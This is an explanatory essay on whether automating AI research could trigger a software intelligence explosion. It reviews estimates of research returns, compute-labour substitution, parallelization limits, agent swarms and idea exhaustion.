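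The ratio is also reliable only if research and software have both grown steadily for a while. Consider a hypothetical field where λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1. A constant staff adds one unit to the software level each year, and after ten years the level is 10. The field then doubles its staff, and a year later the level is 12. Software has grown by 20% and staff by 100%, so the ratio of their logarithmic growth gives an r of about 0.26. Cumulative research has also grown by 20%, and dividing by its growth instead gives the correct r of 1. Leading AI companies have expanded quickly from a small base, so dividing by the growth of their current staff could also understate r.

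### What a time series adds

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare the simple ratio with methods that use a whole series of measurements. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

ln(growth rate of S) = ln δ + λ × ln R − β × ln S

With enough data, a researcher can fit this equation by regression. The estimate of λ depends on whether progress sped up when research effort rose, and the estimate of β depends on whether progress slowed as the software level rose. The simple ratio uses only the two average growth rates, so it gives the same answer whether or not progress ever responded to a change in effort.

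Regression needs much better data than the simple ratio does. Estimating δ, λ and β takes at least three periods of growth, and more to allow for random variation. Software must improve in every period, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Research effort also has to grow unevenly. If research and software both grow at perfectly steady rates, which is when the simple ratio works best, ln R and ln S are perfectly correlated and regression can't separate the effects of duplication and idea difficulty.

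Progress can also come in jumps. The open-source chess program Stockfish, for example, improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore propose models in which software follows a trend with random fluctuations and occasional jumps, and look for the parameters that make the observed history most likely. The estimates of λ, β and r change substantially with a choice as small as whether each unit of research has its own luck or all research done at the same time shares the same luck.

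For most kinds of software, researchers have only an average growth rate. They can start with a wide range of plausible values for λ and β and give more weight to the combinations that would have produced the observed growth. This Bayesian method gives a range for r as well as a central estimate. But with a single data point, they can't test whether the equation fits, and the range for r depends partly on which values they first considered plausible.

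### The published estimates

Computer chess has the best data. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves the program's playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be slightly above 1.

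For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress, and it used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the research input. The central estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Anson Ho, who worked on these estimates, later returned to the question with Parker Whitfill, using the number of published papers as the input and adding language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on this later work.

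| Field | Research input | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.68–0.98 (one standard error) | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision, later estimate | Papers | 1.26 | Includes 1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 | Epoch AI |
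| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | Authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | Authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 | Epoch AI |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |

Language models are the only case in which the whole 90% interval is above 1. The real uncertainty is larger than that interval, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort.

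The individual parameter estimates are less plausible than their ratios. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and a review of earlier studies cited by Erdil and colleagues instead found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. The ratio r could still be about right, because the average growth rates constrain it much more tightly than they constrain λ or β.

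Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a wider range that relies more on judgement. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and argue that improvements made after pretraining could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss, could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. Their overall guess is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if computing hardware stops improving and growing.

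The adjustments are the weakest part of this argument. Improvements after pretraining also take research effort, and counting the gains but not that effort would overestimate r. The figure of 4 is even less certain because most programmers do not design algorithms. Eth and Davidson themselves warn readers not to take it too seriously.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data, while Forethought considers chess less relevant to advanced AI than image recognition. Both positions are reasonable, since the chess estimate is fairly precise but comes from a field that may not resemble AI research, while the vision and language estimates come from the right field but rest on very little data.

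### Who counts as a researcher?

In the Moore's law study, the estimate of r depends heavily on which research is counted. The main measure of research effort rose 18-fold, which gives an r of about 5. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's research that its patents linked to semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold, which would make r about 7. When they counted only Intel's research, effort rose 347-fold, which would make r about 2.6. Intel's research grew far faster than the industry's because it started at only 0.4% of the industry total in 1971.

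Estimates based on OpenAI's staff have a similar problem. The company uses ideas from universities and other laboratories, where research has probably grown more slowly. If the total effort behind its software grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.9 instead of 1.3.

Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields too. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of the network and draw heavily on computer vision research. Adding every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, because most have nothing to do with language models. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out a neighbouring field biases r unless research effort in that field has grown at the same rate as the effort that researchers count.

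Such spillovers were less of a concern in the original study of chips. Bloom and colleagues argue that outside help would have made research productivity appear to rise, so it cannot explain the decline they found. That argument is enough when the question is whether ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't help determine whether r is 0.9 or 1.3.

Some technologies draw on research from so many fields that economists give up on measuring the effort behind them. As Erdil and colleagues recount, the team behind the Moore's law study wanted to include the price of light, but couldn't add up the relevant research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because doubling the budget of an already large field may partly push up salaries or attract less productive researchers.

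Better statistics cannot fully solve these problems. Choosing the measure of research effort that best predicts progress may not help, because Erdil and colleagues found that often none of the available measures predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. Research almost certainly does have an effect, so either the measures are poor or the data are too noisy to reveal it.

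### What counts as better software?

Researchers can't observe the software level directly either, so they have to infer it from a model of how performance depends on compute, and different models can give very different results. National productivity statistics have the same problem. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that China's productivity grew 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004 and another that puts the growth near zero, mainly because the two use different figures for the country's real output. With the same research input, the second estimate would make r almost zero.

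For AI, most estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The estimate for reinforcement learning instead uses the amount of experience a model needs. But the number of AI researchers a company could run on its chips depends most directly on how much compute each one needs while working. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether r is similar for the compute used to train models and the compute used to run them. A complete measure would combine the two and include new capabilities, but researchers have not agreed on how to weigh them.

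The lack of detailed data also hides changes over time. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. An average r of 1.4 over ten years could mean that r stayed at 1.4, or that it fell from 2.0 to 0.8 and is already below the threshold.

Eventually r has to fall. Forethought expects some physical limit to what AI can do with a fixed amount of hardware, and at that limit r would be zero because further research could not improve the software. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that this limit lies just above human ability. Even if they are right, r could fall below 1 long before software reaches that limit.

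### Software and compute grew together

All the estimates for AI come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, and some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the estimates to be too high if compute grows slowly or not at all, partly because efficiency gains such as the transformer's depend on scale.

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. It puts the gain at 20-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for one whose compute grew at the typical rate. On a logarithmic scale, the first gain is just over a third of the second. If the research effort was the same, r would shrink by the same proportion, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 0.7. That is probably too low for a compute freeze at today's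 scale, which is far above 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the reconstruction relies on long extrapolations.

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that counts compute as a research input alongside staff. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that software efficiency grew threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96. With staff alone as the input, the same software growth gives an r of 1.3.

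This estimate avoids the problems of counting papers but leaves out research done elsewhere. The weight on compute is also uncertain because it assumes that a company's spending on each input reflects how much that input contributes. Still, the comparison shows that much of the disagreement over whether r exceeds 1 could come from different definitions of research input.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons the true value could be higher. Most estimates leave out better software for using tools and improvements made after pretraining. AI researchers might learn to predict large training runs from smaller experiments, or focus on methods that need fewer experiments. Talent may matter more than numbers, since a very large group of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. In that case, making AI systems more capable could add more research capacity than making them proportionally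 cheaper.

Only the omitted improvements are a flaw in the existing measurements. The claim that experiments will become cheaper is a prediction about how research will change. The talent argument is about how much research AI systems could do at a given software level. If it is right, automated research could be more powerful even if the historical estimate of r is correct.

Economists have mostly tested the research equation on technologies and economies that grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may fail when the amount of research increases enormously, since it implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress at once. So even a precise estimate of r from past data might not hold for a laboratory with millions of automated researchers.

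### Experiments that could help

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on the existing data would add little. They say researchers should run experiments instead, and they propose three.

- Researchers could separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms by training models with different combinations of old and new methods and datasets. If better data account for most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. But AI systems might also be able to improve the data, for example by filtering it or by creating new problems to train on.
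- A laboratory could randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and compare how many useful improvements they find. Random assignment matters because companies may otherwise give the most compute to their best researchers or most promising projects.
- Researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back progress less.

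The experiment with compute budgets would address the most serious flaw in the historical data, which is that compute and research staff grew at the same time. But it would not measure β, which depends on how much progress the same effort produces at different levels of software. To measure β, researchers would have to repeat the comparison as software improves, or start some teams from older methods.

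A convincing test of whether methods work at the scale of leading models also requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill therefore don't expect experiments to settle the question, but they see some value in observational work, such as checking whether most improvements come from the laboratories with the most compute.

The companies also have data that could improve the estimates without any experiment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring the companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. These figures would replace some of the guesswork about research inputs, although outsiders would still need a reliable measure of how much the software improved.

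## What happens when researchers multiply but computing power does not?

Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a laboratory could gain many more researchers without buying more chips. The number it can run is the compute it sets aside for them divided by the compute each one uses. If better software halves the compute each one uses, the laboratory can run twice as many, but it has no more compute for experiments. How much research speeds up depends on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and on how much of the work researchers can do in parallel.

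### Replacing chips with researchers

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For research that uses two inputs, the standard formula is

F = (w × K^p + (1 − w) × L^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, which replaces R in the research equation. K is compute for experiments, L is labour, whether human or AI, and w is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, p is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use the value it approaches, K^w × L^(1−w).

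Suppose σ is 0.5, the weights are equal, and the laboratory has one unit of each input. Then p is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

When compute (K) and research labour (L) are both 1, output is 1. With K held at 1, doubling L raises output to 1.33, and multiplying L by ten raises it to 1.82. Because 1/L can't fall below zero, adding researchers without adding compute can at most double output. If σ is 2, the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², and output keeps growing as L grows.

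| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Doubling labour gives nearly the same result in every column, so a laboratory that had only doubled its staff would struggle to tell which column applied to it. The columns differ enormously when labour grows a thousandfold, but no laboratory has tried that with its compute held fixed.

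A σ below 1 always limits how far extra labour can raise output, but the limit may be far away. At a σ of zero, the scarcer input determines output, so extra researchers add nothing when compute is scarcer. With equal weights, unlimited labour raises output 2-fold at a σ of 0.5, 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. Economists call inputs with a σ below 1 complements. Evidence that compute and labour are complements would therefore not show that a shortage of chips will soon stop progress.

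### What four companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. A company that minimizes its research costs will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. This shift is larger when σ is higher, meaning that compute can replace staff more easily. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises fourfold when σ is 2 and about 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5.

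Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The pay figures come partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute comes from the cost of renting chips. The headcounts include all staff, because the source did not separate researchers from other employees.

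In the first version of the analysis, the inputs are labour and raw compute, and σ is 2.58, which suggests that companies can replace labour with compute very easily. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, and σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the same companies can hardly replace labour with compute at all.

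An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose pay stays constant, the price of compute halves, and a laboratory quadruples its research compute per employee. Use has quadrupled in response to a halved price, so σ is 2. But if training a leading model now takes eight times as much compute as before, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much, and the laboratory can run only half as many per employee. Measured in these experiments, use has halved in response to a fourfold rise in price, so σ is 0.5. In the real data, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive.

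Researchers need to know whether a method works in large models, which favors the second version. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the analysis should not change σ, but the data are too weak to support that argument. They had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version would fit the data closely even if it were false.

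The first estimate has problems too. Companies bought more compute partly because larger models performed better, and the analysis may mistake this for a response to falling prices. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and a different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a value below 1 means that fixed compute limits output, however much labour is added. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put that limit at roughly 300 times the starting output.

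### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers who are short of compute can run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the size of a leading model predicts the result as well as a full-size test, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. In the example with a σ of 0.5, that would raise the limit on output from 2 to 2,000, although the laboratory would need thousands of units of labour to get close to it.

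Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their model and note that, if it stays fixed, it changes neither σ nor the conditions for runaway progress. A one-off improvement raises the limit, but a growing number of researchers eventually reaches it again. To avoid it indefinitely, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

muP, which lets developers tune a large model on a much smaller one, suggests that some improvement is possible. The history of the transformer is less encouraging. Its advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown with scale, so a researcher who ran one small test would have missed most of its value. A researcher who ran several small tests of different sizes might have noticed that the advantage was growing, but would have had to trust that the trend would continue over many orders of magnitude.

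More labour can also make each experiment more informative. Researchers can design tests more carefully, look for answers in old results, and drop weak ideas before using any compute on them. This is the main reason to think σ could be above 1. The opposing view is that careful thought can't fully replace experiments, so researchers eventually have to run the tests that need a lot of compute.

Software progress should also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but the benefit depends on what researchers need to test. Suppose a laboratory has enough research compute for one training run as large as that of its leading model. If software efficiency doubles, it can train two models that match the old one. But its new leading model also uses the more efficient methods, on as many chips as before, so the laboratory still has enough compute for only one run at the new frontier. Software progress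 therefore relieves the shortage if experiments on last year's models are good enough, but not if every new method needs a test at full size.

### Work that has to wait

Even with plenty of chips, a large group of researchers can't do everything at once. The duplication parameter, λ, accounts for overlap between researchers, but it treats every doubling of their number as helping by the same proportion, whether the laboratory starts with ten researchers or ten million. The proportion can't stay the same at every size if some research steps must follow others.

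Gene Amdahl described this problem for computers in 1967, and the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies his law to AI agents. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, n workers can speed it up by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When 5% of the work is sequential, no number of agents can make the job more than 20 times as fast. Ten agents make it 6.9 times as fast, a hundred make it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand make it 19.6 times as fast. Estimating λ from the increase from one agent to ten would give 0.84, but estimating it from the increase from a hundred to a thousand would give only 0.07. Extrapolating from small teams could therefore badly overestimate what very large ones can do.

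*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents on tasks where an agent can start a step only after all the steps it depends on are finished. Researchers face the same constraint when they search for a better training recipe by modifying one they have already tried. Chai scores each group by the share of steps it completes and by the best result among them. These scores can diverge because extra agents may try hundreds of variations on early recipes while the most promising series of recipes still advances one step at a time.

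Training runs also take time that extra researchers cannot remove, because each adjustment to a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments side by side, and can shorten a single run up to a point. But if each improvement had to be confirmed by a month-long run before anyone could build on it, the laboratory could make at most 12 successive improvements a year. Adding researchers could lead to better choices of what to test each month, but it couldn't raise that limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a model of the whole feedback loop. When research is very fast, the time needed to produce each successor model becomes the constraint.

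### How many researchers can a laboratory use?

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard growth models omit limits on how much adding parallel researchers can speed up progress. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one. Standard models allow for diminishing returns to researchers, yet they still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast.

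Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers ways of organising AI agents into teams. In this model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw research input and the amount that current tools allow people and machines to use productively. If a laboratory's tools allow it to use only 10,000 agents productively, a million agents are no better until the tools improve.

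The outcome then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing research input, the standard conclusions about automated research still hold. If they fall behind the research input but improve faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates, though more slowly than the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that, automation might raise technology's growth rate without making it keep rising.

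This changes what we can conclude from r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, meaning software has improved more slowly than the research input behind it, Trammell agrees that progress on fixed inputs will not accelerate indefinitely. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that it will, because the historical data come from a time when a lack of researchers probably limited progress more than a lack of ways to use them did.

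The argument shows that a limit could matter, but it doesn't estimate when. Trammell acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied this, and still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without training or introductions, which could produce a large one-time jump in the number of copies a laboratory can use. Each copy might also become more capable, which would help even if the number of copies stayed the same.

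Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Every group needs the same period because progress also slows over a longer project as the easy improvements run out, which is a different kind of diminishing return.

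### What swarms of agents have achieved

Developers have begun running hundreds or thousands of AI agents on one problem, in groups often called swarms. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares experiments on such groups with the assumptions behind forecasts of runaway progress. He concludes that extra agents mainly help a group solve problems faster and do much less to help it solve harder ones. He finds that the gains on harder problems often rise only with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly.

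The forecasts assume much larger gains from adding researchers. In the illustrative model by Eth and Davidson of Forethought, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill, who themselves consider it unrealistic.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support Naam's view on harder problems. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), going from one agent to ten produced most of the improvement. Given two hours, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

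That result is weaker evidence against large swarms than it might seem, because λ describes how fast research goes. If ten agents needed 20 hours to match what a hundred did in two, the work would be perfectly parallel, with a λ of 1. If they needed eight hours, λ would be about 0.6, and the larger group would have used two and a half times as many agent-hours. The final score is the same in both cases, so only the time taken to reach it can show how well the agents worked in parallel.

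Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. Economists' estimates for human teams are similar. At those values, doubling the pace of work would take about 2.7 to 4 times as many agents. Ord's estimates are well below the values in the forecasts, but they still describe a power law, and adding agents can bring large benefits. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If Ord's range applied all the way from one agent to 10,000, a single agent would have needed between one and six years.

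Nobody knows whether the problem required that many agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but that running the comparison would have been too expensive. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to using many agents. He thinks a threefold speedup in AI research is possible but doesn't expect a hundredfold one soon.

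A study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, so teams might be more useful there than Ord's range implies, although the study covers only a few examples.

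Older experiments may also be a poor guide to how well newer agents work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many groups of agents relied on elaborate instructions and predicted that this would change. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work.

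### The jump to a billion agents

Naam first compares the experiments and forecasts for up to 100 agents, then extends the curves to a billion agents. On the longer chart, one unit is each curve's own gain from one agent to ten. The table shows the total gain in these units for several curves, assuming each keeps its shape.

| How returns grow with the number of agents | Gain from one agent to a billion |
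|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9 units |
| Power law with λ = 0.5 | 15,000 units |
| Power law with λ = 0.7 | 500,000 units |
| Power law with λ = 1 | 110 million units |
| Power law with λ = 1.4 | 170 billion units |

Much of this seemingly overwhelming difference could come from the choice of scale. Suppose each tenfold increase in agents added five points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. A billion agents would then add 45 points, or nine of Naam's units. If the time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, they could complete tasks about 512 times as long. Measured by task length, the gain would be 511 units instead of nine. A test score that rises logarithmically with the number of agents can therefore correspond to a power law in a more useful measure, such as task length, and the forecasts are about software efficiency rather than test scores.

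The choice of unit also hides the size of the first gain. That gain counts as one unit whether ten agents do slightly better than one agent on a task or ten times better.

Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion is risky, whether the curve is a power law or logarithmic. Research has sequential steps, so a power law is unlikely to hold that far, and Naam has good reason to distrust forecasts that assume one. But a logarithmic curve measured on today's agents does not show what better-trained agents could do, and Naam acknowledges that the data are more limited than he would like. The experiments give good reason to doubt a λ of 1.4, but they are not enough to estimate how much a billion agents would achieve.

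Naam also argues that logarithmic returns to the number of researchers would be too weak to sustain runaway progress if each doubling of efficiency took a fixed percentage more research than the last. This follows because the number of researchers grows only in proportion to efficiency, so its logarithm would soon fall behind the amount of research needed. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

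### Does a field use up its ideas?

Adding researchers also helps less if they all explore the same ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 to see whether large breakthroughs narrow what a field explores. They focused on AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and large language models, which they date from 2022.

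To measure attention, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to calculate how unequally papers were spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025, while AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. However, attention had not narrowed after AlexNet, so this part of the evidence rests on what followed a single breakthrough.

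They base their claim about exhaustion on a count of nouns. They treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea, which is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers both that year and the next. An idea counts as dead after three years without being stable, though it can return later. The stock of active ideas is every noun that has ever been stable, minus those currently dead.

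Lu and colleagues fitted an S-curve followed by an exponential decline to this stock for each period. Each breakthrough raised the level at which the curve flattened, but the stock then fell below that level. The fall was slight after AlexNet and much steeper after the transformer. After 2022, the curve seemed to bend downward again before reaching its new level, though they say they need more years of data to be sure.

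The fitted curves are weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Each has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains only six yearly counts, so a curve could fit almost any pattern. The latest years are also hard to measure, because a noun counts as stable only if it appears often enough the following year, and the data end in December 2025.

Counting nouns can show whether researchers are writing about a wider or narrower range of subjects. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they used different software to extract the nouns and when they counted phrases instead. But the count gives a new product name the same weight as a major discovery, and it misses new ideas described in old words. "Attention" was an ordinary noun long before it named the mechanism at the center of the transformer. The count also doesn't measure how much any idea improves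 AI. Researchers estimate that efficiency rose several-fold a year while the range of subjects was narrowing, so a narrower search has not prevented rapid progress with existing methods, though it may leave fewer ideas for later methods to build on.

The result does not carry over directly to copies of an AI model, because the narrowing among human researchers comes partly from careers and publishing. More than half of the researchers who changed fields moved into AI, typically in mid-career, and a simulation in the paper shows how peer review can favour the tastes of the most prolific authors. AI agents have no careers to protect, and a laboratory could assign them to neglected subjects.

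Sharing the same parameters can also make copies of one model think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Statistics gives a rough idea of how much similarity can reduce the benefit of adding agents. If the errors in any two agents' judgements have a correlation of c, the average of n agents' judgements is about as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, both a thousand agents and a million agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

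That calculation applies to judgements such as which experiment to run next, and matters less for routine work like writing code. Developers may also be able to reduce the correlation. Trammell expects further training could eventually make groups of AI agents more varied than human teams, because a neural network is much easier to change than a brain. A laboratory could test how much the correlation matters by giving the same research problem to a group of identical copies and to an equally large group drawn from several models.

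## Can AI that improves AI outrun diminishing returns?

When AI systems do the research, better software also lets a laboratory run more researchers on the same chips. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may not, because each improvement adds research capacity but can also make the next improvement harder to find. A software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with physical compute and human staff held fixed, happens only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

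### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

In the research equation, dS/dt = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β), S is the software level, R is research input, λ is the duplication parameter and β is idea difficulty. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to S, so we can replace R with a constant times S. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

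(dS/dt) / S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Doubling S multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ and makes progress 2^β times harder. As software improves, the growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β (r = λ/β is above 1) and falls if λ is smaller (r is below 1).

The equation also implies that each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the first doubling takes three months.

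| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.0 months | 3 months | 3.0 months |
| Second doubling | 2.7 months | 3 months | 4.0 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.9 months | 3 months | 9.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 3 months | 43 months |
| All ten | 19 months | 30 months | More than 13 years |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, which takes 19 months at an r of 1.2 and more than 13 years at 0.7. Values closer to 1 differ less at first. Ten doublings take about 23 months at an r of 1.1 and 43 months at 0.9, so an observer might need several doublings to tell whether a laboratory's r was above or below 1.

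The duplication parameter λ changes the pace but not the dividing line. If λ were 0.3 instead of 1, ten doublings would take about 26 months at an r of 1.2 and just under four years at an r of 0.7. Strong duplication therefore weakens both the acceleration and the slowdown.

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With r = 1.2 and λ = 1, the software level would become infinite after about 27 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. Such a curve could still describe real progress well for a while, just as an exponential curve describes a growing population until it runs short of food.

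Ord also shows that progress can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite. This would happen if the growth rate rose with the logarithm of the software level instead of a power of it. Economists' models exclude this possibility because they assume a power law.

### A simulation with a ceiling

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add an initial jump in speed and a ceiling. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, while compute for experiments stays the same.

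The research itself speeds up much less. In the simple economic model that Davidson and Houlden use, λ is 0.6 and labour and compute contribute equally to research. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Thinking 30 times as fast has a larger effect, a further factor of 5.5 (30^0.5), because it doesn't duplicate work. The combined speed-up is about 15. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. This is partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements already.

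After this jump, r determines whether progress accelerates further. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4 to include better capabilities and improvements after pretraining. They then lower it to 1.2, because compute would no longer grow and returns should worsen over time. These adjustments nearly triple the estimate and then cut it by 70%, so we shouldn't read much into the result being slightly above 1.

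In the simulation, the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point, a distance that Davidson and Houlden admit is partly guesswork. r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

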